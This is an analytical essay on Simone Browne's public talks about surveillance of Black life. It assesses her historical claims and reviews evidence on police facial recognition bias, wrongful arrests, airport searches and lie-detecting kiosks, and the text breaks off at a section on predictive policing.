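# Simone Browne's talks and interviews on facial recognition, policing and airport screening

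## Browne's public record and the history it starts from

Simone Browne is a sociologist at the University of Texas at Austin who studies surveillance and Black life. She grew up in Toronto. Her best-known work, *Dark Matters: On the Surveillance of Blackness* (2015), treats surveillance and transatlantic slavery as parts of a single history. Since then she has spoken in lectures, podcasts, radio interviews and magazine pieces about facial recognition, airport screening, doorbell cameras and predictive policing, which is software that uses past police data to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved. She tends to start in the eighteenth century, so her argument depends heavily on how well that history supports it.

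Browne told Bryant (2018), in *Smile, You're on Camera*, a feature for the university's liberal arts magazine, that she was writing a dissertation on Canada–US border security when Canada introduced its permanent resident card after September 11, 2001. The card was considered secure because it used biometrics, the measurement of the body (face, fingerprint, iris, voice) to identify a person or check an identity. The card made Browne curious about whom such technologies target and who opts in to them. She finished the dissertation, *Trusted Travellers*, at the University of Toronto in 2007.

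The University of Texas at Austin's *College of Liberal Arts Faculty* for spring 2026 lists Browne as an associate professor, with appointments in African and African Diaspora Studies and in sociology, among others. In February 2026 the university announced, in *Changes to Departmental Structure in the College of Liberal Arts*, that it would fold her main department, African and African Diaspora Studies, into a new Department of Social and Cultural Analysis along with three other departments. According to Texas Public Radio's *Facing political pressure, UT Austin speeds up ethnic and gender studies consolidation* (2026), the merger was set for that fall, about a year sooner than faculty had expected.

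Outside the department, she is research director of Critical Surveillance Inquiry, a group that, according to the Social Science Research Council's profile *Simone Browne*, organises research and exhibitions on the ethics of surveillance technology. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington research and advocacy organisation, also lists her among its people. EPIC's *Simone Browne* gives her university posts but no title at EPIC, so it is safer to describe her as affiliated with the center than to assign her a specific advisory role.

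EPIC gives the working title of Browne's second book as *Like the Mixture of Charcoal and Darkness* and says it is about artists whose work deals with the surveillance of Black life. The Wexner Center for the Arts' *Past Talks & More* lists the title as *Art on Surveillance*. A chapter plan in Arts Writers' *Simone Browne* is organized by the artists' materials, including plexiglass, glitter, synthetic hair and electronic waste.

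### What survives of the talks

Interviews are the best record of Browne's own words. Garcia-Rojas interviewed her for the news site Truthout in *The Surveillance of Blackness*, and Browne helped edit the transcript. The podcast *Imagine Otherwise*, from the editing company Ideas on Fire, has a fuller but rougher transcript, in which her word "absenting" appears as "accenting" and "app scenting". In 2020, the year of the George Floyd protests, she gave interviews to WIRED and the radio programme Marketplace. Marketplace published an edited version of its interview as *How constant surveillance puts protesters at risk* (Wood, 2020). Canadian Art's *Dark Matters* (2020) is a first-person piece that she dictated to an editor.

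Other appearances are recorded in other people's accounts. A graduate student wrote up her 2015 lecture in UC Davis' *Simone Browne Explores Surveillance through the History of Slavery*, and The Intercept summarised its event with Browne, Naomi Klein and Shoshana Zuboff. Two lectures are on video: a Barnard College keynote, listed in *Dark Matters* by the college's research center on women (BCRW), and a Microsoft Research talk, *Acrylic, metal, blue and a means of preparation*.

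For the most recent talks there are only announcements: the Annenberg School for Communication's *University of Texas at Austin Professor Simone Browne To Give 2025 Transit Talk* (2025), the Carver Museum's *Lecture* (2025), a notice from Ohio State University, and Syracuse University's *CRS Distinguished Scholar Lecture* (2026). They indicate what she planned to talk about but don't record what she said.

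| Date | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2015 | "Black.Life.Forms.", University of California, Davis | Organiser's report, UC Davis |
| February 2016 | *Imagine Otherwise*, episode 9 | Audio and transcript, Ideas on Fire |
| March 2016 | Truthout interview | Edited transcript, Garcia-Rojas |
| 18 January 2018 | *Life & Letters*, UT Austin | Reporter's article with quotations, Bryant |
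| 17 February 2018 | Keynote, Scholar & Feminist Conference, Barnard | Video, BCRW |
| 5 February 2020 | *Canadian Art* | As-told-to text, Canadian Art |
| 2020 | WIRED | Published interview |
| 11 September 2020 | Event with Klein and Zuboff | Organiser's summary, The Intercept |
| 18 September 2020 | Marketplace | Edited transcript, Wood |
| 27 October 2021 | Microsoft Research lecture | Video and abstract, Browne |
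| 24 April 2025 | Transit Talk, Villanova University | Announcement, Annenberg School for Communication |
| 10 June 2025 | Carver Museum, Austin | Announcement, Carver Museum |
| 2025–26 | Society of Fellows series, Ohio State | Announcement, Ohio State University |
| 2026 | Distinguished Scholar Lecture, Syracuse | Announcement, Syracuse University |

A paraphrase of Browne can differ from her own words in ways that matter. While writing *Dark Matters*, she asked the CIA and the FBI for their files on Frantz Fanon, the Martinique-born psychiatrist and anticolonial writer who died in the United States in 1961. According to Bryant, both agencies refused to confirm or deny that files existed. On the podcast, Browne said that the CIA answered that way but the FBI sent a few documents, including a review of one of Fanon's books. She also said of the CIA's reply that she knew "something is there".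 The reply can't show that, since an agency can give it whether or not it holds a file.

### Starting with the slave ship

Browne came to use the missing file as an image for an omission in her own field. She argues that scholars of surveillance have left out Black history and Black thinkers. Her example is again Fanon, who lectured in Tunis on closed-circuit cameras trained on shop workers and on bosses who listened in on telephone operators. The French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose account of surveillance became the standard one, taught at the same university six years later. Browne told Ideas on Fire that she knew of no recognition of Fanon's lectures in connection with Foucault's work. She suggests that Fanon may have influenced Foucault but does not claim to have shown it.

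Foucault's central example was the panopticon, a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century. One unseen guard at the center can look into every cell. The prisoners never know when he is looking, so they always behave as if he is. According to the organiser's report, Browne began at Davis with Bentham's sea voyage to Constantinople in 1785. He noted in passing that the ship carried eighteen young enslaved Black women "under the hatches". Browne asked what a theory of power would look like if it started there.

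On the podcast she added that the plan of the panopticon and the well-known plan of a slave ship date from about the same time, but she doesn't show that either influenced the other. Their purposes were also opposite, since Bentham wanted his prison built and abolitionists circulated the ship plan to end the trade. Her rereading works better as a criticism of the theory. Bentham's prisoner polices himself because someone might be watching, whereas captors controlled the people in a ship's hold with chains and guns and did not need them to police themselves. Scholars who take the prison as their model of surveillance will have little to say about watching that accompanies open violence, and Browne's criticism on this point seems fair.

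Her other early cases concern identification by the body. She told Bryant that branding enslaved people marked the body "as a site of surveillance". Owners' notices about runaways recorded their looks and clothes, what they had taken and which languages they spoke. The *Book of Negroes*, a British ledger from the American Revolution, listed the names, birthplaces and physical descriptions of 3,000 Black people who had escaped to the British lines. Clerks wrote down a lost eye or pockmarks because, as Browne put it, others might still claim these people as property.

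These cases differ more than the short versions of her argument suggest. A brand burned into the skin identified the owner, whereas a fingerprint reader identifies an individual by features the body already has. The ledger is closer to a modern identity document, though its clerks described bodies rather than measuring them. The same entry that made someone traceable also supported that person's claim to be free. Bryant calls the ledger one of the first large-scale uses of the body for identification by a state. That is the reporter's wording, and checking it would require a comparison with other early registers.

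Browne calls what connects the cases racializing surveillance, meaning surveillance that draws and enforces boundaries between people along racial lines. She told Garcia-Rojas that racialization is "an effect and a practice", so watching helps to make a racial group by attaching rules and suspicion to some bodies and not to others. This is a stronger idea than unequal surveillance, in which the authorities watch some existing groups more closely than others. Browne doesn't object to all surveillance, and said on the podcast that people in Flint, Michigan, needed surveillance of their water and their politicians.

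The Davis talk also introduced two terms for responses to surveillance. Dark sousveillance refers to the ways Black people have evaded it or turned it back, and critical biometric consciousness refers to public debate and rights over body data.

### The lantern laws

Browne's most-repeated example is New York City's lantern laws. When Garcia-Rojas asked about "17th-century" laws that kept "the black body" lit at night, Browne replied that they dated from the eighteenth century and applied to enslaved people who were Black, mixed-race or Indigenous. They had to carry a lantern with a lit candle if they walked about the city after sunset without a white companion. Any white person could stop someone who did not have one. Browne said the law set "various punishments" but did not describe them.

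Other people often leave out the word "enslaved" when they retell this, but the duty to carry a light depended on legal status. Enforcement could hardly have kept to that distinction, though, because a white New Yorker who saw a Black stranger without a light could not tell at a glance whether the stranger was free. This is presumably part of what Browne means when she writes, in a passage Bryant quotes, that the laws marked Black, mixed-race and Indigenous people "as security risks". On that reading, the lantern law is a very good example of racializing surveillance, because a rule for enslaved people was in practice applied by color.

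Browne then connects the lantern laws to two present-day police practices. The first is stop-and-frisk, in which police stop people in the street and pat them down for weapons. She told Garcia-Rojas that the laws show "the legal framework" for it existed long before our time. The second is Omnipresence, a New York Police Department programme that kept floodlights and flashing patrol-car lights on through the night at certain housing projects. She credits this comparison to Josh Scannell, then a graduate student at the City University of New York. She makes a more modest claim about links like these, saying only that such practices "have a history and are not necessarily new".

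### Descent or likeness

The modest version is easy to accept, but the claim about a legal framework is much harder to accept because legal descent leaves evidence, such as a statute that later lawmakers kept or copied, a court that relied on it, or a police force that took over the duty. Browne points to none of these in her interviews. Modern stop-and-frisk rests on *Terry v. Ohio*, a 1968 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed police officers to stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime and to frisk a person they reasonably think is armed. The lantern laws required no suspicion of any other offence, because an enslaved person without a candle was already breaking the law. They also let any white resident make the stop. The laws had nobody left to apply to after New York abolished slavery in 1827.

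The two do work in a similar way. In both, one group has to account for walking down a street, and somebody else has wide discretion to demand the account. Browne could reply that one descends from the other through habit and expectation rather than through statutes. That may be true, but it also needs evidence, such as ordinances or police orders from the decades after 1827, and she doesn't supply it in these conversations. Slave patrols, which she mentioned to Wood along with "plantation control", look like a more promising place to search for an institutional link because they were organised bodies with policing duties, but she doesn't trace that link there.

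The floodlights are an even looser match. A lantern singled out the person carrying it and moved with them, whereas a floodlight falls on everyone in a courtyard and picks out Black residents only to the extent that the police choose mostly Black housing projects to light. Some residents may also want the floodlights, while the lantern was there for other people's benefit. In both cases, the authorities make people visible without giving them a choice.

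Browne's other comparisons suggest that she is usually looking for likeness rather than historical descent. She told Bryant that the lantern laws made human beings part of colonial New York's lighting. Her modern parallels were a 2012 marketing stunt in Austin, in which an agency paid homeless people to carry Wi-Fi hotspots, and a 2010 rule in Tampa, Florida, that roadside solicitors wear reflective vests. She is asking who has to serve as equipment for everyone else, and the comparison is a good one whether or not the lantern laws influenced the Tampa rule.

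On the podcast, Browne called her method "genealogy". In Foucault's sense, a genealogist uncovers the forgotten conditions under which a present-day practice came to seem normal, and doesn't have to show an unbroken chain. An abstract in McGill University's *AHCS Speaker Series* similarly uses the phrase "the historical present". Genealogy is a defensible way to write history, but it does not support a claim about legal frameworks, and the two get mixed together when she has to fit the argument into one interview answer.

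Javier Arbona, who introduced Browne at Davis, praised the book for opening up new kinds of theory in surveillance studies, and its prizes included awards from the Surveillance Studies Network and the American Studies Association. This reception is good evidence that Browne changed what her field pays attention to, but weaker evidence on a point of New York legal history, which is a question for historians of colonial law and policing to settle.

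Much of Browne's case about current technology holds whether today's practices descend from the lantern laws or merely resemble them. If a police department's face-matching software picks out the wrong Black man, the harm to him is the same either way, and finding out how often this happens requires testing the software.

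## Facial recognition, misidentification and the limits of correcting bias

A police face search is normally one-to-many identification, in which software compares a face with every photograph in a database to find out who the person is. This is harder than one-to-one verification, the check that unlocks a phone, in which the software compares a face with a single stored image. Police often start with a poor picture, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software locates the face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. It then gives each photograph in the database a score for how closely its template matches.

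In its test of a police search system, the National Physical Laboratory (2025), Britain's measurement institute, explains that police operators can limit the results by capping the number of photographs the software returns and by setting a threshold, the lowest similarity score that counts as a possible match. Photographs above the threshold make up a candidate list. An officer looks through the list, picks a face or rejects them all, and should then investigate further before arresting anyone.

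A search can go wrong at every step. *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing set of results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists underexposed photographs of dark-skinned people as one cause of false non-matches, in which the system fails to recognise someone who is in the database. In a false match, the system declares two different people to be the same person. If the suspect's photograph isn't in the database, the search should return nothing, and any face it does return belongs to the wrong person. The officer may not notice the error, because the software has picked that person out of a huge number of others for looking like the suspect.

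Larger databases produce more false matches. In a hypothetical example, if the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, a search of a million photographs will return one false candidate on average. If the rate for some group is ten times higher, a search for a member of that group will return about ten.

This assumes that the higher rate applies to every photograph in the database. In practice, software mostly confuses people of the same sex and similar ancestry, so it also matters whose photographs the police hold. People from a group that the police have arrested more often will have more lookalikes in a custody database. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Britain's Police National Database has more than 19 million custody photographs. At one false match per million comparisons,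 each search would turn up about 19 wrong people.

### What official tests have found

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) contains the best-known measurements, covering 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The mugshots were labelled by race. For other photographs NIST had only the country of birth, so it used 24 countries with little long-distance immigration and treated birthplace as a rough proxy for race. Many of the algorithms produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, often ten to a hundred times as many in one-to-one comparisons, so the tenfold gap in the illustration is at the low end. The gaps varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate algorithms also had some of the smallest gaps.

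A survey of the industry can't tell anyone how the product in their local police station performs. The British test comes closer, because the National Physical Laboratory examined the algorithm that forces were using on the national database. It measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a candidate anyway. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives the results at a lower threshold setting:

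| Person searched for | Searches returning a false candidate | Per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |

The figure for Black people as a whole mostly reflects the results for Black women, for whom the system returned false candidates about 25 times as often as for Black men. The algorithm was seriously flawed, and people chose to run it at a setting that made the flaw more damaging. A stricter threshold would return fewer false candidates but would also miss more real suspects, which the police did not want. Wilding and Boffey reported that forces complained that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using a system known to be biased.

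The Information Commissioner's Office complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office replied that it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. That is probably an improvement, although a test with too few people can fail to find a significant gap.

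The technology has also become much better overall. Grother, who runs the NIST tests, described "broad durable gains" in slides that follow one Denver company's algorithms from 2017 to 2026. He also warned about the risk of legacy algorithms. A police force can keep using an old product for years after better ones come out. So the claim that facial recognition doesn't work on Black faces is too broad in 2026, but we can't assess whether developers have solved the problem without knowing which product is used and with what settings.

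### Prototypical whiteness

Browne attributes such gaps to prototypical whiteness, the design of technology around white bodies as the standard case. She builds on the philosopher Lewis Gordon, whose phrase, she told Canadian Art, is "white prototypicality". Such gaps can arise without a racist engineer. A developer might train the software mostly on light-skinned faces, a technician might set a camera's exposure for light skin, or a police force might choose a threshold because the average error looks acceptable. Each treats one kind of face as normal, and people with other faces get more of the errors.

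In NIST's 2019 tests, several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, unlike most other algorithms. This supports the idea of a prototype, since software seems to do best on the kinds of faces most common in its training data. It also suggests that the prototype is white only where white faces dominate that data. The British figures suggest that race is only part of the prototype, because one that was white but not also male would not obviously produce such a gap between Black women and Black men.

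Engineers usually try to correct bias by training on more varied faces, which should reduce both false matches and false non-matches for Black people. The police then question fewer innocent people because of false matches. But they can also find more of the Black people they look for, including people at a protest or people whose only connection to a crime is having been nearby.

### Unseen, or mistaken for someone else

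Browne seems at first to hold incompatible views on whether inaccuracy in facial recognition is a benefit or a disqualifying fault. In February 2020 she told Canadian Art that many face recognition systems are "ill-equipped to accurately recognize darker skin tones" and that there was something "liberatory" in going unseen. In September she told Wood that if the technology wrongly identifies one person, "then it's not working at all".

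Distinguishing the two errors mostly resolves the conflict. In a false non-match, the system fails to recognize a person, and in a false match, it mistakes them for someone else. Anyone who distrusts the police can consistently welcome the first and object to the second. Browne's claim to Canadian Art was also fairly modest. She said only that non-recognition had "some productive possibilities", and she went on to discuss artists rather than how to avoid arrest.

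But going unrecognised doesn't always protect people in practice, a problem she doesn't discuss in either interview. When software misses the right person, it may still return others who look similar, and one of them may be arrested instead. For a Black suspect, many of those people will be Black. The police can also respond to missed suspects by lowering the match threshold, which increases false matches for everyone. And where a face scan controls access, people the system fails to recognise are turned away.

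The Wexner Center for the Arts announced *Mimi Ọnụọha and Simone Browne in Conversation* (2025) as a discussion of the "risk, power, and potential of being unrepresented" in systems that sort people. The wording is the organiser's, but putting risk first seems right.

### The one-error standard

Browne's remark to Wood sets a standard that no method of identification could meet. Eyewitnesses pick out innocent people, and so do police officers who think they recognise someone from a video. If one mistake meant that a method wasn't working at all, the police would have to give up every method. It would be fairer to judge face searches by how often they lead to wrongful arrests, what they achieve, and what the police would have done without them.

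Supporters of police use argue that a search can produce a lead where there was none. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation, Miami police ran 2,500 searches, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Sarah Jones, the British policing minister, called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. Supporters can add that a match is only a tip, which detectives then check. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would throw an officer out of his office for offering a match as probable cause, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

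But police have arrested a growing number of people after a false match. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, written in 2026 for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), name fourteen in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March 2026, but the ACLU's list of names is easier to check. Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026) and a Jacksonville father called "Nick" in Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) bring the total to at least sixteen.

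Sixteen is small compared with the thousands of searches police run, but it is a minimum. People can't report an error they never hear about, and in Miami fewer than 7 percent of defendants learned that police had used the software. Detroit gives a better sense of the rate. Its police ran 100 searches in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, and one led to the wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. A rate of one known wrongful arrest per 100 searches is poor for a tool meant to supply tips.

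Most of the people on the list are Black, including all three from Detroit. The best known is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020. The ACLU's *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn't Commit* explains that a search had found similarities between grainy footage of a theft and his driver's licence photo. The controlled tests are much better evidence of the software's bias than the race of the victims. Detroit is mostly Black, so three Black victims there would be unsurprising even if the error rates were the same for every race.

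The cases do show how the later checks fail. Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to an email list of police and private investigators, and a recipient ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. According to Yu and Wessler, the detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike, and never checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

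A face search can make eyewitnesses less reliable, so their identifications are not an independent check on the software. In at least seven of the cases, police put the software's match into a photo line-up and a witness chose it. Two witnesses picked out Robert Dillon, a Florida man who said he had been more than 300 miles away. Such a line-up shows one person whom the software selected for resembling the suspect, alongside others whom it did not select. Comparing the software's error rate with an eyewitness's therefore misses part of the harm.

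In her answer to Wood, Browne also made a stronger argument than the one-error standard. She said that these technologies "rely on this idea that they are perfect", and that they operate in a system where Black people are already criminalised. The first claim does not describe official policy accurately. According to Osorio's complaint, for example, his local police department's own rules treated a match as a lead, not as proof of identity.

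It is more convincing as an account of what officers do. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that police routinely ignore such rules and arrest the top match. It is hard to establish from the known cases that this is routine, but they do show that a written warning is a weak safeguard. The detective in Osorio's case denies wrongdoing. The judge let the suit go ahead in November 2026 and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

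The second half of Browne's argument would hold even if the algorithm were perfectly unbiased. If police run four times as many searches per head on one group as on another, that group will have four times as many false matches per head at the same error rate. Shops can create the same imbalance by their choice of where to put cameras. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to flag supposed shoplifters from 2012 to 2020, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods. Staff acting on bad matches confronted customers and searched an eleven-year-old girl. Correcting the algorithm would have reduced the number of bad matches, but not the inequality caused by the choice of neighbourhoods.

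### When the identification is correct

Some of Browne's examples don't depend on error. She told Wood how police in Philadelphia identified a protester from pictures showing her tattooed arm and unusual T-shirt. They searched for the source of the shirt and found a comment she had left on the shopping site Etsy, which led them to her Instagram and LinkedIn profiles. Prosecutors eventually charged her. Browne's worry here is the trail of data that people leave behind. She doesn't mention face recognition or suggest that police had the wrong woman. She also doesn't say what the charge was, which a listener would need to know to judge whether the search was excessive.

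Her other protest example is Geofeedia, a company that sold police a tool for monitoring social media. She told Wood that it worked with police forces to flag keywords including "Black Lives Matter" and "jihad". She has also said that police in Boston combined Geofeedia with face recognition, but according to the documents the ACLU obtained, this happened in Baltimore, during the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray. Technical.ly (2016) reported that the force was the Baltimore County police, one of several agencies that had come into the city.

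According to the company's case study, quoted in The Washington Times (2016), officers ran social media photos through face recognition to find people with outstanding warrants and arrest them "directly from the crowd". The case study was promotional material, so the company had reason to exaggerate. When CBS News' Baltimore station asked the ACLU's David Rocah about it, he began his answer with "If that's true". If it is true, the practice would discourage people from protesting even if every match was correct, because anyone with an unpaid fine or a missed court date would have a reason to stay at home.

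A larger current case is Mobile Fortify, a smartphone app that US immigration agents use to scan the faces of people they meet and compare them with images in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use in Operation Metro Surge, which sent thousands of federal agents into Minnesota. Unlike detectives searching a shop's footage, who start from a crime, agents can use the app to scan a person in the street without a crime to investigate. A false match could lead to detention on the spot, before anyone has looked for other evidence.

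Gurmu and colleagues write as advocates, drawing on a submission to a United Nations expert on racism. They point to older findings that face recognition is less accurate on darker skin and to heavier policing of Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but the argument would be stronger with an error rate for the app itself or a count of scans by race. Their account of the encounters is more revealing. Agents can't see whether someone is a citizen, so they collect identifying information from people regardless of status. White New Yorkers enforcing the lantern laws had similar difficulty telling free people from enslaved people. A more accurate app would spare some people a wrongful detention, but it would also let agents identify more of the people they stop, including citizens.

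## Airport screening, predictive policing and doorbell cameras

Besides face searches, which are supposed to identify people, Browne has spoken about systems meant to assess whether someone is dangerous. These systems can put people under suspicion before they have done anything. Most of her examples come from airports.

### Security theater and the O'Hare searches

Critics of airport security usually use "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Browne is more interested in what this theater requires of travellers. In Bryant's summary, she describes screening as dependent on their anxiety and compliance. The idea is that uncomfortable people will give themselves away if they are "up to no good". But the screening itself may make travellers uncomfortable, and officers may search them because of their hair, gender or self-presentation. Someone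 searched for these reasons has more reason to look nervous the next time.

In *Dark Matters*, Browne uses a related term, racial baggage, for the way that "race and racism weigh some people down at the airport". When Garcia-Rojas read her that phrase, Browne talked about migrants landing at the Italian port of Lampedusa, who had told agencies that smugglers put many Somalis, Nigerians and other sub-Saharan Africans at the bottom of the boat. She compared this to the slave ship. The image is powerful but has little to do with airports. A lawsuit she described on the Ideas on Fire podcast illustrates the term better.

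Black women brought the suit, saying that officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport had singled them out for invasive searches. Browne, speaking from memory, got some details wrong. She called the agency a "prior iteration" of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens people before they fly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anderson v. Cornejo*, the women sued over searches by the Customs Service, which looked for contraband on arriving passengers. Browne also connected the suit with the ACLU. She may have been thinking of two other cases, since the ACLU's *Racial Profiling Report Calls for Judicial Review of Border Searches* mentions suits it brought over Customs searches of two Black women.

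The O'Hare plaintiffs alleged that inspectors strip-searched them in windowless rooms, took some of them to a hospital for X-rays and gynaecological examinations, and never found any contraband. In 2003 the judge ruled that at least some of the searches violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. He also found enough evidence of racial discrimination for several women to pursue that claim. The government settled with 87 women in 2006 for about $1.9 million without admitting liability, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Reached in O'Hare Passenger Search Case* (2006).

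A settlement can't show whether the women's experience was typical. For that the best source is GAO's *U.S. Customs Service* (2000), a study by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers about 102,000 passengers whom Customs searched in fiscal years 1997 and 1998. These are its estimates for US citizens in 1998:

| Passengers searched | Likelihood of X-ray | Likelihood that X-ray found contraband | Likelihood of strip-search | Likelihood that strip-search found contraband |
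|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.007 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Black women | 0.064 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| White men | 0.005 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Black men | 0.046 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

The numbers come from a statistical model and appear to be odds rather than percentages. If so, 0.28 means that about 22 in every 100 searches found something, and 0.59 means that about 37 did.

Among women Customs had already selected for a search, inspectors were about nine times as likely to X-ray a Black woman as a white woman, yet the X-rays of Black women found contraband much less often. This suggests that inspectors X-rayed Black women on weaker evidence, since equally good grounds should have led to roughly similar success rates. Comparing these rates is only a rough test, and Customs pointed out that the country a passenger had flown from could also affect the decision, which GAO had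 no data on.

Inspectors strip-searched Black women more often than white women, but also found contraband on them more often. They strip-searched Black men less often than white men, even though searches of Black men turned up contraband far more often. The strip-searches therefore don't show a simple pattern of bias against Black travellers. The strongest evidence of unfairness concerns X-rays of Black women, and it would be easy to miss in figures broken down only by race, which supports Browne's insistence on looking at race and gender together.

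The study also supports her account of security theater. In its handbook, Customs told inspectors to look for cold sweats, a flushed face and avoidance of eye contact. In a sample of 70 search reports, signs of nervousness were the most common reason inspectors gave for a patdown. About 97 percent of the frisks and patdowns found nothing.

### A machine that looks for nervousness

Browne told Wood that airports offer a glimpse of "the future that's already here", and gave the example of AVATAR, the Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time. AVATAR is a kiosk with an animated interviewer on a screen. Browne said that it asks travellers questions, measures changes in their voice, sweat or heart rate, and assigns them a threat category. She attributed it to a company, but a research center based at the University of Arizona developed it with money from the Department of Homeland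 Security.

*Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, describes how the AVATAR kiosk worked in Nogales, Arizona, on the Mexican border. The kiosk asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had ever used another name, of people applying for a programme that lets low-risk travellers cross more quickly. The software compared the applicant's voice in each answer with that person's own baseline and flagged any answer that differed sharply, which an officer could then ask more about. These trials measured only the voice, although the developers planned to use cameras and eye trackers as well.

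The personal baseline partly answers one of Browne's objections. Speaking to Garcia-Rojas about similar technology at Israeli airports, she asked, "Who gets marked as 'angry' prior to any reaction?" She had in mind the stereotypes of the "angry Black woman" and the "threatening Black man". AVATAR compared a Black woman's voice in one answer with her voice in others, so it didn't need a general standard for how a calm person sounds. But the software could not identify the cause of a change in her voice. A question about other names might unsettle her because she was lying, had been through a bad divorce, or had once been detained by an officer over a similar name. The officer who saw the flag would have to guess the reason, and stereotypes could influence that guess.

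Nunamaker and colleagues completed 258 interviews but left testing the accuracy of the flags to later studies. The University of Arizona (2013) announced another trial, at Bucharest's airport, with Frontex, the European Union's border agency. A trial with Canada's border agency followed. According to San Diego State University's *The Lie-Detecting Security Kiosk of the Future* (2016), the kiosk could tell when travellers were curling their toes. By the time Browne described AVATAR in 2020, border agencies had tried it in the United States, Romania and Canada. Privacy International's *US finds border AI kiosk system too slow for operational use* reports that the developers claimed a success rate of 60 to 75 percent.

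Even the top of that range would be poor for an airport. If 100 of every 100,000 travellers are lying about something serious, and the kiosk is right 75 percent of the time about liars and honest people alike, it would flag 75 liars and 24,975 honest travellers, so officers would question 333 honest people for each liar.

Better AI may not fix this. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 computer models that tried to detect lies from written or transcribed words. Average accuracy was 74.4 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and large language models had not raised it. Only about one in eight of the research reports they reviewed used statements whose truth anyone could check. Models also did worse on data from a different source than their training data, as airport data would be.

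Evidence on faces is even less encouraging for border use. The European Union's iBorderCtrl project tried to judge travellers' honesty from their expressions and head movements during an interview with an avatar. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that the original method behind it was 43 to 54 percent accurate, which is about chance. The same paper reports much better results for its own system, but a job applicant exaggerating in an interview differs greatly from a smuggler at a border. Some facial signs of lying may be real. *SVC 2025* (2025), a paper on a lie-detection competition, cites earlier research in which liars pressed their lips together more and gave fewer genuine smiles. Even so, a small average difference like this can be useless for judging an individual passenger.

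Reading emotions is a separate problem from detecting lies. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that actors photographed responding to detailed scenarios portrayed only three of thirteen emotions with even moderate consistency. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study from northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions in faces. But *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found twelve dimensions of facial expression that distinguish one emotional experience from another. Browne's remark that affect is "socially constructed" seems too sweeping, because faces do carry some information about feelings. Even a perfect fear detector, though, couldn't distinguish a smuggler from a passenger who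 is afraid of flying or of the officer.

### Face scans and who can refuse them

The face scans that most travellers encounter at American airports have a more limited purpose. At a TSA checkpoint, a camera typically compares the traveller's face with the photograph on their identity document, which is called one-to-one verification. The TSA introduced the scan as optional, so a traveller can ask an officer to check the document by eye instead. At the border, Customs and Border Protection often searches for the traveller's face among photographs of the passengers it expects on a flight.

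Travellers' right to refuse to be photographed at the border depends on their citizenship. A rule in force since December 26, 2025 allows the Department of Homeland Security to photograph all non-citizens when they enter or leave the country, including children and older people whom earlier rules exempted. US citizens can ask for a manual passport check instead, but this option helps only those who know about it and feel able to hold up a queue. Browne's point about anxiety and compliance applies here too, although the cameras are used to check identity, not to infer intentions.

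### How predictive policing confirms itself

Browne has said very little on the record about predictive policing. In 2020 she taught a class with the artist American Artist at the School for Poetic Computation (SFPC), a small art and technology school in New York. A student, Cy X, wrote the account of the class in SFPC's *Surveillance Studies*. American Artist brought up PredPol, software that forecast where crimes were likely to happen, in connection with the artwork *My Blue Window*. The account's criticism of PredPol is Cy X's own and can't be attributed to Browne.

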